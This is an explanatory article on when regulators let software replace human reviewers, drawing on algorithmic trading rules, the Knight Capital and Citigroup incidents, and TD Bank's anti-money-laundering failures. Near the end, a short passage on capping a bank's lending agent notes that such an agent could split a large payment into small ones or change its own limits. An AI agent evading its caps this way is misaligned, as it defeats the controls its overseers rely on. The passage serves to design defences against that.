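# When regulators accept automated oversight in place of human review

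## What it means for a machine to replace a human reviewer

Automated oversight is the use of software to check, flag, block or report on the behaviour of staff or another system. The software may apply a fixed rule, such as a cap on the size of a payment, or it may be an AI model. In human review, a person examines a decision or action and can approve, change or stop it. Firms increasingly rely on automated oversight because their systems make more decisions than people can check, and because some of those systems are now AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited human direction. Regulators have to decide how far software may replace human reviewers, and their answers vary by country, industry and kind of decision.

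A bank that lends online might use two programs. A lending model reads each application, scores the applicant, and approves or refuses the loan. A second program, the monitor, checks the model's output and might raise an alert when an income figure is missing or when the model refuses many applicants from one postcode. The bank also employs loan officers, and most disputes about automated oversight concern how a firm like this one divides the work between the monitor and the officers.

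### Where the person stands

The phrase "human in the loop" describes different roles in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper, traces it to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human responses help to train the model. A firm could therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if people only label its training data.

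In the stricter sense, a human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. At a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, a loan officer would sign each decision before the applicant hears of it. A human on the loop monitors the system as it acts. The bank's approvals and refusals go out automatically, and the officer follows them on a screen and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command sets the system's limits but does not review individual cases. The bank's credit committee decides whether to use the model and how large a loan it may grant, then looks at monthly totals. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from In Principle, illustrates human in command with an AI system that decides salary rises. The people in command check that the results as a whole respect some level of parity, and nobody examines individual rises.

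In practice, firms blur the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the process can produce a decision without the person. It cannot when the human is in the loop. When the human is on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent, change or override the result. For example, if a bank requires a loan officer's signature, loans wait while the officer is at lunch, but if the officer only has ten minutes to veto each loan, they go out anyway. An influential older scale of automation puts approval and veto at adjacent levels, five and six, which obscures how different they are.

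Official texts do not all use "human in the loop" in the strict sense. The European Union's expert group on AI, in its 2019 guidelines, defined it as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". This is closer to being able to stop the system than to having to approve each decision. According to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the guidelines also treat this form of control as often impossible and not necessarily desirable. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses the strict sense in the draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), where the term means human approval of all decisions.

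Timing matters as well as position. If an officer reviews last week's refusals on Monday and finds a fault, the bank can correct the model, but last week's applicants already have their letters. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight, which affects later decisions but leaves earlier ones unchanged. If the bank holds the letters until the officer has reviewed the batch, the Monday review can still change each outcome.

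None of these positions guarantees that the person does anything useful. Under the FSB draft, oversight is "meaningful" only if the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An officer who must approve 500 decisions in a morning may lack all three. In Baum and Laux's terms, that officer is a gate but not an overseer. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect applicants better than a perfunctory one in it, so requiring a person to approve every decision is not necessarily the strongest form of oversight.

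### Three roles for the monitor

Oversight also has several steps, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists as monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In its hospital example, a radiologist notices an inaccurate AI output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Software can take over some of these steps and leave others to people, so the same monitor can play quite different roles. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar point about AI systems in general. Its *What is ADM* (automated decision-making) describes roles ranging from decision support to triage and classification.

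At the bank, the monitor may **assist** an officer who still sees everything. It highlights the missing income figure, and the officer reads the application and decides. This is still human review, though it may be weaker. Baum and Laux propose testing independence by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the machine's representations. An officer who has only ever read applications through the monitor's highlights perhaps could not. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, adds to the risk.

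The monitor may instead **select** what the officer sees. It sends the officer 1,000 of the day's 50,000 decisions and lets the rest through. Or it may **act alone**, blocking or releasing loans with no reviewer, so people learn of a mistake from the records or a complaint.

Selection replaces human review of every item that the monitor does not select. Firms tend to describe it as human review with software support, which is fair for the 1,000 flagged decisions. For the other 49,000, the monitor's result takes the place of a reviewer's judgment that nothing needs changing, and no person revisits it. The gate test shows this when applied to each decision separately, because all 49,000 letters would go out exactly as before if the officers were removed.

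The best evidence of how software replaces a human reviewer in practice comes from hiring. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, although a human clicked the button each time. Most of the employers it dealt with had thought their tools only supported decisions. A coloured score and a long list of applicants are enough to let software choose whom a person considers, even if nobody at the firm intended it.

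The ICO also rejects a defence that employers might offer, that people designed and configured the scoring. It does not count this work as human involvement in the decision, because it happens long before anyone applies and cannot alter a particular outcome. In the ICO's view, people have to be involved in the decision about every candidate, including those with low scores. These findings concern recruitment, but the reasoning applies fairly well to lending, since a low credit score can also lead to refusal. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions that significantly affect a person.

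Selection also limits what the officers can know. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 decisions are wrong and that the monitor catches four in five of the errors. The officers correct 400 wrong decisions, and the other 100 go out. The officers can count false alarms but not missed errors, because their queue holds only the decisions the monitor flagged. Somebody has to check unflagged decisions to find the missed errors, and even a random check of 1,000 would turn up only about two. *In Principle* treats the rule for choosing cases as an open question. It describes periodic testing of results, whether or not anyone has challenged them, as good practice where a firm can reverse its system's decisions.

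There is still a reasonable case for having people review only selected decisions. An officer with a short list of doubtful loans has time to read them and a reason to read carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, which decays into rubber-stamping as volume grows. It recommends layered oversight, in which people set objectives and review totals for the whole system, monitor its exceptions, and approve individual decisions above a certain value or where the affected group is vulnerable. A bank that did this might well make fewer mistakes than one that had a person sign off on every loan. It would still have replaced human review of most loans, and whether that was justified would depend on how well its monitoring worked.

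### The cost of looking at everything

The pressure to replace human reviewers comes largely from the volume of decisions. If a bank has 50,000 decisions a day to review and each takes three minutes, the work takes 2,500 hours a day. At seven working hours each, the bank would need about 357 reviewers, before allowing for holidays, training or second opinions on hard cases.

A better model reduces the need for human review, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to the size of the reduction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The comparison was not about loans, and a bank would presumably want a higher target, but applying the two shares to the lending example gives a sense of how much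 the review load could differ.

| Share of decisions that a person reviews | Decisions a day | Hours a day | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50,000 | 2,500 | 357 |
| 39.2% | 19,600 | 980 | 140 |
| 29.6% | 14,800 | 740 | 106 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 7 |

Two systems that score almost the same on an accuracy test would differ by 34 in the number of full-time reviewers they need. A bank would understandably prefer the monitor in the last row, which selects 1,000 cases.

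AI agents increase the number of actions a person would have to approve. An agent that handles a loan from start to finish might request documents, query databases and write to the applicant. At twenty actions per application, a bank that receives 50,000 applications a day would have a million actions to approve daily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approving every action as inherently impossible for agents that plan and act over a long task. Human-on-the-loop monitoring then depends on a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and higher-level review depends on a record of what the agent did. Many firms have so far limited their agents' autonomy. A study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention and that 74% relied mainly on human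 evaluation.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that it is incoherent for firms to expect general-purpose AI to save analysts' time while keeping analysts' judgment over the same work. Serious review takes up the time and expertise that the tool was supposed to free. The paper concedes that this objection is weaker for narrow tools, where a person only has to judge whether an output makes sense in its wider context. A credit score is arguably narrow in this sense, but an agent that reads the accounts and writes the case for the loan is not. *In Principle* accepts that review takes this time, and suggests that some high-volume systems may have to run more slowly to allow real oversight.

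### Doing the check and answering for it

Software can perform a check, but it cannot be accountable for one. Whoever is accountable must explain a failure, put it right and bear the penalty, and software cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. The FSB draft accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring of AI agents, but states that "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of it.

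This separation lets regulators accept automated oversight. A regulator can let the bank's monitor clear 49,000 loans a day and still hold the bank responsible for each one, which gives the bank a reason to test the monitor. But accountability supplies only an incentive. A head of lending who has no figures for the errors the monitor misses cannot fix them, however severely the regulator may treat her afterwards. The penalty also does little for an applicant who could not buy a house because the bank wrongly refused a loan.

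### What acceptance means in law

Whether a regulator "accepts" a monitor depends on the kind of legal authority behind the acceptance. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulator or other body can make binding rules if a statute gives it that power, and firms must obey those too. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law and what it expects of firms (a supervisory expectation), but it is not law. Enforcement is the action a regulator takes against a particular firm on particular facts.

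Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. For involvement to count as meaningful under the ICO's guidance, someone must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision before the firm applies it. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* describes that updated guidance as a draft, with a statutory code of practice to follow. The ICO tells employers that they may either keep meaningful involvement in every decision or let the software decide and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. Employers without adequate safeguards risk enforcement action and fines, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean*.

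A binding rule can permit automated checks or require them. Rules on algorithmic trading require them, so a firm that relies on people alone breaks those rules. Acceptance in guidance is weaker. It means the regulator is unlikely to object for now, but the regulator may change its mind and a court may read the law differently.

The FSB states that its activities are not binding and that following its practices does not release a firm from local law. Skadden nevertheless expects, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), that the practices will influence how national regulators supervise firms. The final version, which The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported in October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval. A bank without such triggers breaks no binding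 FSB rule, but its supervisor may ask it to explain their absence at its next examination.

Enforcement is the hardest evidence to interpret. A fine shows that a regulator found one arrangement unacceptable on one set of facts. The absence of fines may mean that regulators approve or that no regulator has investigated.

To understand a regime, one has to ask what the machine may do, what a person must still do, what proof the firm must hold, and who is accountable when the monitor fails. A regime can be strict on one of these questions and lenient on another. For example, a regulator may let software perform every check but still hold a named manager accountable, or may require a human signature without asking whether the signer read the file.

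## Algorithmic trading, where automated controls are required by law

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least some features of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. A faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first warning. The United States and the European Union therefore require firms to apply automatic limits to orders before they reach the market, and firms cannot substitute human review for these limits.

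Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out. This still counts as algorithmic trading under the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), because a computer has set part of the order. Firms might otherwise argue that the trader's approval takes them outside the EU rules, since EU law defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention".

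### How an order reaches the market

Suppose a trader wants to sell €4 million of shares in one company but types an extra zero, so the order is for €40 million. The firm's trading, risk and compliance staff have already agreed two limits for this kind of order. Orders above €3 million trigger a warning to the trader, and orders above €10 million cannot go out.

The warning is a soft block, which holds the order until the trader responds and which the trader may override. The €10 million maximum is a hard block, which the trader cannot override, so it stops the mistaken order. The correct order for €4 million would have set off the warning too, and a trader who sees warnings on good orders every day will probably learn to dismiss them. ESMA therefore recommends that traders have to take an active step to pass a soft block, such as entering the figures again. It treats hard blocks as compulsory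 and strongly recommends adding soft blocks.

ESMA expects firms to prevent the trader from getting round the hard block by changing the limit or splitting the order into eight pieces of €5 million. If the firm does want to sell €40 million, EU law allows an exception for that specific trade in exceptional circumstances, once risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The order therefore stays blocked unless people release it. Human review usually works the other way round, as in the earlier example, where loan decisions went out unless people stopped them.

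Once the trader has corrected the figure, an execution algorithm might split the €4 million "parent" order into 200 "child" orders of €20,000 and send them out over the day. Each child order is far below every limit, so a check on single orders would not detect a fault that made the algorithm keep selling after the 200th. ESMA therefore expects firms to also compare the running total with the parent order. Other automatic checks reject prices outside a set range (a price collar), cap the number of messages the firm sends, and disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated employee turns it back on.

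After an order reaches the market, people are on the loop, monitoring it with the help of automatic alerts. If trading goes wrong, they can use a kill switch, which EU law calls "kill functionality", to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. A kill switch cannot reverse a completed sale, so the blocks that act before an order reaches the market are especially important.

### What the American and European rules require

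The American rule is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), known as the Market Access Rule. According to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), it applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold, which the firm sets in advance for each customer and for itself as a whole. The controls must also be reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders with an implausible price or size.

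The rule requires firms to prevent such orders "systematically". The SEC has read this strictly. In its first case, it found that having staff watch a screen was not enough, because the screen could not stop an order. At least once a year, a firm must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

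The EU rule is longer and more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires a firm to apply price collars, maximum order values and volumes, message limits and the repetition limit before sending an order. The firm must also automatically block an order if it knows that the trader has no permission to trade that instrument, or if the order threatens the firm's own risk thresholds. The United Kingdom kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

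RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor the firm's algorithmic trading in real time while the firm is sending orders. The risk function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. In ESMA's view, the head of the trader's desk is not independent enough for this role, and an IT department lacks the necessary powers. Risk and compliance staff must have the knowledge to understand the trading, the skill to follow up alerts and the authority to confront traders. These requirements cover ability and authority, two of the three elements in the FSB's draft definition of meaningful oversight, but RTS 6 does not mention the third, incentive.

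Alerts must reach these staff within five seconds of the event. According to a companion regulation for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the limit is this short because alerts must be as close to instant as technology allows to be effective.

A firm must test an algorithm away from live trading before deploying it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. Every year the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and governance. The risk function writes the validation report, internal audit (where the firm has one) audits it, and senior management approves it. The annual stress test checks whether the firm's systems and controls can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

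### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its order router for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an installation of new code in which a technician missed one of eight servers and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. When customers' orders arrived with that flag, the old function began sending child orders. It should have stopped once each parent order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested the function. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight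 was left with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, and it lost over $460 million.

Staff had chances to catch the problem. An internal system sent 97 emails that referred to the error before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. At the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any automatic control over the firm's total exposure. The main monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so the people watching had to know them. While trying to fix the fault, technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction as well.

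Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, trading would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, and positions would have reached nearly $150 million by the time a person reacted one minute later. An automatic stop could have cut the router off once positions reached a firm-wide capital threshold. The SEC found that Knight violated the rule by not having one.

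The SEC blamed human procedures as well as missing software. It found that a simple check by a second person could have prevented the incident, and that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's compliance reviews also failed. Before the rule took effect, staff had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive later signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC counted this as a violation too, even though the wording was a drafting mistake.

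Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million payment, much smaller than the trading loss, and described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The risk of such a loss may not be enough to make a firm build an automatic stop. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data, and afterward it fixed mainly that one problem.

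### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had many of the controls that Knight lacked, but two British regulators still fined it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets and conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the size in one field on the screen. Because a data feed was down, the software had substituted a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58,000,000. The trader took this for the expected figure.

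A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) classifies 65 of the 711 as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling through the list, then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion. The pop-up appeared at 08:56 and orders began to enter the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two boxes.

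| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The electronic trading system did not accept part of it | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended part of it during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Part remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Firm actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

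The firm sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

The FCA put most weight on the London desk's lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since May 2013, and at its 2022 level of $4 billion it would have cancelled the entire order. London had only a soft block at $100 million, and with the data feed down, its warning could not display the basket's value. Other limits existed but were too loose. The hard block on each stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup cut to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading when a stock's price moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic's volatile markets, and nobody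 reviewed it again until after the incident.

Human monitoring also failed, even though the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of the first order. The team that normally handled these alerts was on leave. The desk covering for it was busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and did not at first connect the fall with its own firm. A second team relied on software that, by the PRA's count, had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 09:31. By then the trader had noticed the mistake, at 09:07 on a separate screen that showed the desk's risk, and had cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts.

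The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them, a test that could have exposed the gaps.

The incident is good evidence against relying on a human in the loop to catch this kind of error. The trader had to approve the order twice and did so both times, which in Baum and Laux's terms makes the trader a gate but not an overseer. The pop-up's poor design may limit what the incident shows about human review in general. The FCA faulted that design and believes that good pop-ups help traders to pause and reflect, but it still regarded the basket-level hard block as the primary control. A hard block works whether or not the trader is paying attention, though people still have to create it, set it at a sensible level and revisit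 it.

### AI in trading systems

Neither RTS 6 nor the wider EU law on investment firms mentions AI, but ESMA's February 2026 briefing applies the existing rules to it. Some firms now use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms turn into orders, often with no human intervention. ESMA expects firms to account for the full range of possible signals when setting their limits, and regulators to check whether annual self-assessments cover AI. It says firms should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

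Compliance staff are required to understand their firm's algorithms in general terms, which ESMA interprets to mean that the algorithms should be explainable. This may be difficult for a large neural network, but a price collar works the same way whether a person, a formula or a neural network produced the order. Because the EU AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as a high-risk use, these older controls remain the main legal restraint on it. The Act's list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

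Recent evidence suggests that firms find automated controls easier to get right than human oversight of them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade on their own account and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, or had compliance staff who did not understand them well. In some cases, a few employees had to handle a large volume of market-abuse alerts. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that the regulator required two firms to formally attest that they would make progress.

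The FCA based its review largely on the firms' own assessments and documents, along with a data request and meetings. This is weaker evidence than a test of the controls, especially as Knight's own assessment had also been favourable. ESMA was less positive after a 2024 exercise with national regulators, which followed a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

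### How far the example extends

In algorithmic trading, regulators require a machine to make the first decision and will fine a firm that leaves it to people. However, trading is well suited to automation. The firm knows both the value of an order and the limit before it sends the order. It can test a hard block by sending an oversized order through a test system and checking whether the block stops it. If the block stops a legitimate order, staff can usually release it, though it may trade at a worse price.

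A bank would struggle to test a monitor that flags unfair loan refusals the way it tests a price collar, because people would first have to agree on which refusals were unfair. That can't be determined from a single number, and two experienced loan officers might disagree after reading the same file.

RTS 6 requires automation both for enforcing order limits and for detecting market manipulation, but it leaves judgments about manipulation to people. Software blocks an order that breaks a size or price limit unless people make an exception. Manipulation depends on what a trader was doing and why, so a firm cannot define all of it with fixed limits. The regulation therefore requires automated surveillance that produces alerts, generally by the start of the next trading day. Staff investigate the alerts, and the compliance function decides what to do, including whether to report the trade to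 the authorities.

But many restrictions on an AI agent can also be written as hard limits. A bank could cap the amount its lending agent pays out in a day, allow payments only to verified accounts, restrict the databases it can change, and disable it after a set number of repeated actions. The FSB's approval thresholds for agents' payments rest on a similar idea. No one has to understand the model to apply these limits, and each takes effect before the money leaves. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, they would probably prevent more harm than reviewers clicking through approvals.

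Such limits need the same care as trading limits. An agent could split a large payment into small ones, as a trader might slice a blocked order, so the bank would have to cap the total as well as each payment. It would also have to prevent the agent from changing its own limits.

Hard limits also work better against harmful actions than against harmful refusals. An agent that wrongly turns down a thousand applicants pays out nothing, so it stays within every cap. The bank could stop the agent automatically when refusals in one postcode suddenly double. That would catch some faults, but an officer would still have to read the files to find out whether the refusals were wrong.

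## Money-laundering alerts and model risk rules at US banks

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. A large bank handles far more transactions than its staff could read, so it uses software to choose which ones an analyst will examine. US regulators accept this, and most of the disagreement is about how a bank should prove that its software picks the right transactions.

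### How a payment becomes an alert

A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, including smaller ones that add up to more than that. Software can apply this test as easily as a trading firm's software applies a limit on order size. Suspicion is harder to define. Under the rules summarised in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), a bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of at least $5,000 when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect", for example, that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts.

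The order concerns TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, and describes its monitoring in unusual detail. The bank's software sorted payments by type code and compared them with "scenarios", rules that describe a suspicious pattern. One scenario raised an alert when a personal account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days. A team of investigators then read the alert, a second team took the cases that needed more work, and between them they decided whether to file a report.

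If the software has no code for a type of payment, no scenario applies to it. If a payment has a code but fits none of the patterns, the software raises no alert. In both cases, nobody at the bank reviews the payment unless an employee happens to notice it or the police ask about it.

In May 2021, an employee's referral led a TD Bank analyst to accounts with apparent links to human trafficking. None of the accounts had set off an alert for that activity. In another case, a supposed heating and air-conditioning company told the bank that its annual sales were at most $500,000, then moved more than $3.5 million in nine months. The bank reported the company only after law enforcement got in touch.

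### Letting a model rank or close alerts

Because money laundering is rare among ordinary payments, most alerts are false alarms. Some banks therefore add a model that scores each alert by how likely it is to lead to a suspicious activity report. A bank can use the scores only to rank alerts, so that investigators start with the most suspicious, or it can also let the model close the lowest-scoring alerts without a person reading them. Automatic closure replaces human review at a second stage, since the scenarios that generate alerts have already excluded most payments from review.

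Ranking alerts has less of a safety advantage over closing them when investigators cannot keep up. In 2018 TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts and left thousands uninvestigated for almost a year. If a model had ranked that queue, the lowest-ranked alerts would have gone unread for as long as the backlog lasted. A bank that openly closes alerts below a certain score at least has a written rule it can test.

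A bank probably gains little legal protection by having software close an alert. The reporting duty covers transactions that the bank has reason to suspect, and an alert records that its own system found something unusual. The bank would struggle to argue that it had no reason for suspicion merely because it had chosen not to have a person review the alert.

Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success in compliance work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. An investigator who reads an alert alongside a model's score can make that judgment, though automation bias may weaken it. When the model closes alerts itself, the people who set the score below which alerts close have to make that judgment beforehand, and the people who review a sample of closed alerts have to make it afterwards.

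### Permission to experiment and a duty to certify

In December 2018, FinCEN and four banking agencies issued a joint statement encouraging banks to try new methods against money laundering, including AI. The agencies said that a failed pilot should not in itself bring criticism from examiners. They also said that if a new system found suspicious activity the old one had missed, they would not automatically assume the old system was deficient. Banks might otherwise avoid testing a better system for fear that its findings would incriminate them. The statement was guidance and did not relieve banks of their duty to report suspicious activity.

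New York State had already imposed stricter requirements on the institutions it licenses. Its rule, Part 504, sets standards for transaction monitoring and requires each institution to certify its system every year. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), the institution may submit either a board resolution signed by each director or a finding by a senior officer. According to CRISIL, an analytics firm, the signatories certify that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken all the steps needed to confirm compliance, and that to the best of their knowledge the monitoring complies.

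The state softened the rule between the proposal and the final version. The *Redline of Proposed vs Final Rule* replaces a senior officer's certificate of compliance with a resolution or finding that confirms "the steps taken to ascertain compliance". The proposal would also have barred institutions from adjusting their systems in response to high numbers of false alarms, according to WilmerHale, while the final rule gives them some flexibility. They must still record changes to rules and thresholds and periodically test the system from end to end.

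Part 504 holds people responsible for the system as a whole but does not require a person to read each alert. Similarly, the US Market Access Rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls.

### TD Bank and the transactions nobody examined

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, to fail to file accurate cash reports, and to launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and five employees helped one of the networks.

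The bank and its US parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, imposed a further $450 million penalty (OCC, *Fact Sheet*, 2024).

FinCEN's order shows that employees knew about the gaps, in some cases for years.

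| Type of payment | What the software missed | What staff knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic transfers through the ACH network, such as wages and bill payments | It had no codes for 98% of them | Staff proposed a scenario in 2012 and a senior manager rejected it |
| Cheques and other monetary instruments | Nearly all | The manager who later ran the programme knew about cheques by 2017 |
| Other funds transfers | About half | A comparison with a new system exposed the gap in 2023 |
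| Payment apps other than Zelle | More than $100 billion had no suitable monitoring | An internal assessment recommended coverage in January 2019 |
| Zelle, a payment app | The bank relied mainly on scenarios designed for larger payments | A manager noted that Zelle payments got lost among wire transfers |

The Zelle scenarios show how a monitor can cover a type of payment and still miss almost everything. Zelle had limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days. The scenario for outgoing transfers flagged customers only if they sent at least $9,000, or 90% of the 30-day limit, within five business days. The bank told a regulator about these scenarios but did not describe their thresholds.

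The cost of human review caused much of this. When internal audit found in 2018 that the software did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. Staff could therefore remove countries from the list but not add them. A later review found that adding all the high-risk countries to the scenarios for cash machine withdrawals would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. Managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

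A bank with overworked investigators thus has a reason to set its software to monitor less, and the usual measures of performance may even improve as a result. TD Bank's alert backlog returned to "green" status in 2020, when most of its transactions were still producing no alerts. This incentive is arguably the strongest argument for letting a model close alerts, since a bank that can handle more of them cheaply has less reason to keep its scenarios narrow. But the bank could also tune the model to close any alerts its investigators have no time for.

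The bank's tests did not reveal the problem either. After 2017 its annual assessments stated that the software covered ACH payments, when it covered only international ones. Nobody had checked which types of payment reached the system. A test of how well investigators handled alerts would also have missed the problem, because the unmonitored payments produced no alerts.

More human attention would not necessarily have helped. The bank produced a separate report on its largest cash customers. In 2020 the report included a New York-area clothing company that handled $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. An analyst highlighted the company, but the officer in charge of the programme asked only that the report come out quarterly instead of monthly.

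The settlements show that a bank can be liable for transactions its monitor never examined, but not that it is liable for every crime the monitor misses. FinCEN's case rested on wilfulness, which in civil enforcement includes reckless disregard and wilful blindness, and the bank admitted only the facts in its guilty pleas. The software also used fixed scenarios, so the case is indirect evidence about AI monitors. Wilfulness would be much harder to show if a bank had tested an AI monitor carefully and disclosed its weaknesses.

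### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed in April, would make regulators focus more on whether a programme works and less on its paperwork. A programme would need risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer in the United States. These requirements do not include human review of each alert. The officer would be in charge of the monitoring and have the authority and resources to run it, and the bank could decide how much of the daily work to give to software.

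The proposal encourages banks to use AI but does not require any particular technology. Responsible experimentation would not by itself raise a bank's risk of enforcement. When deciding whether to take enforcement action against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had used AI or other advanced tools effectively and could show results.

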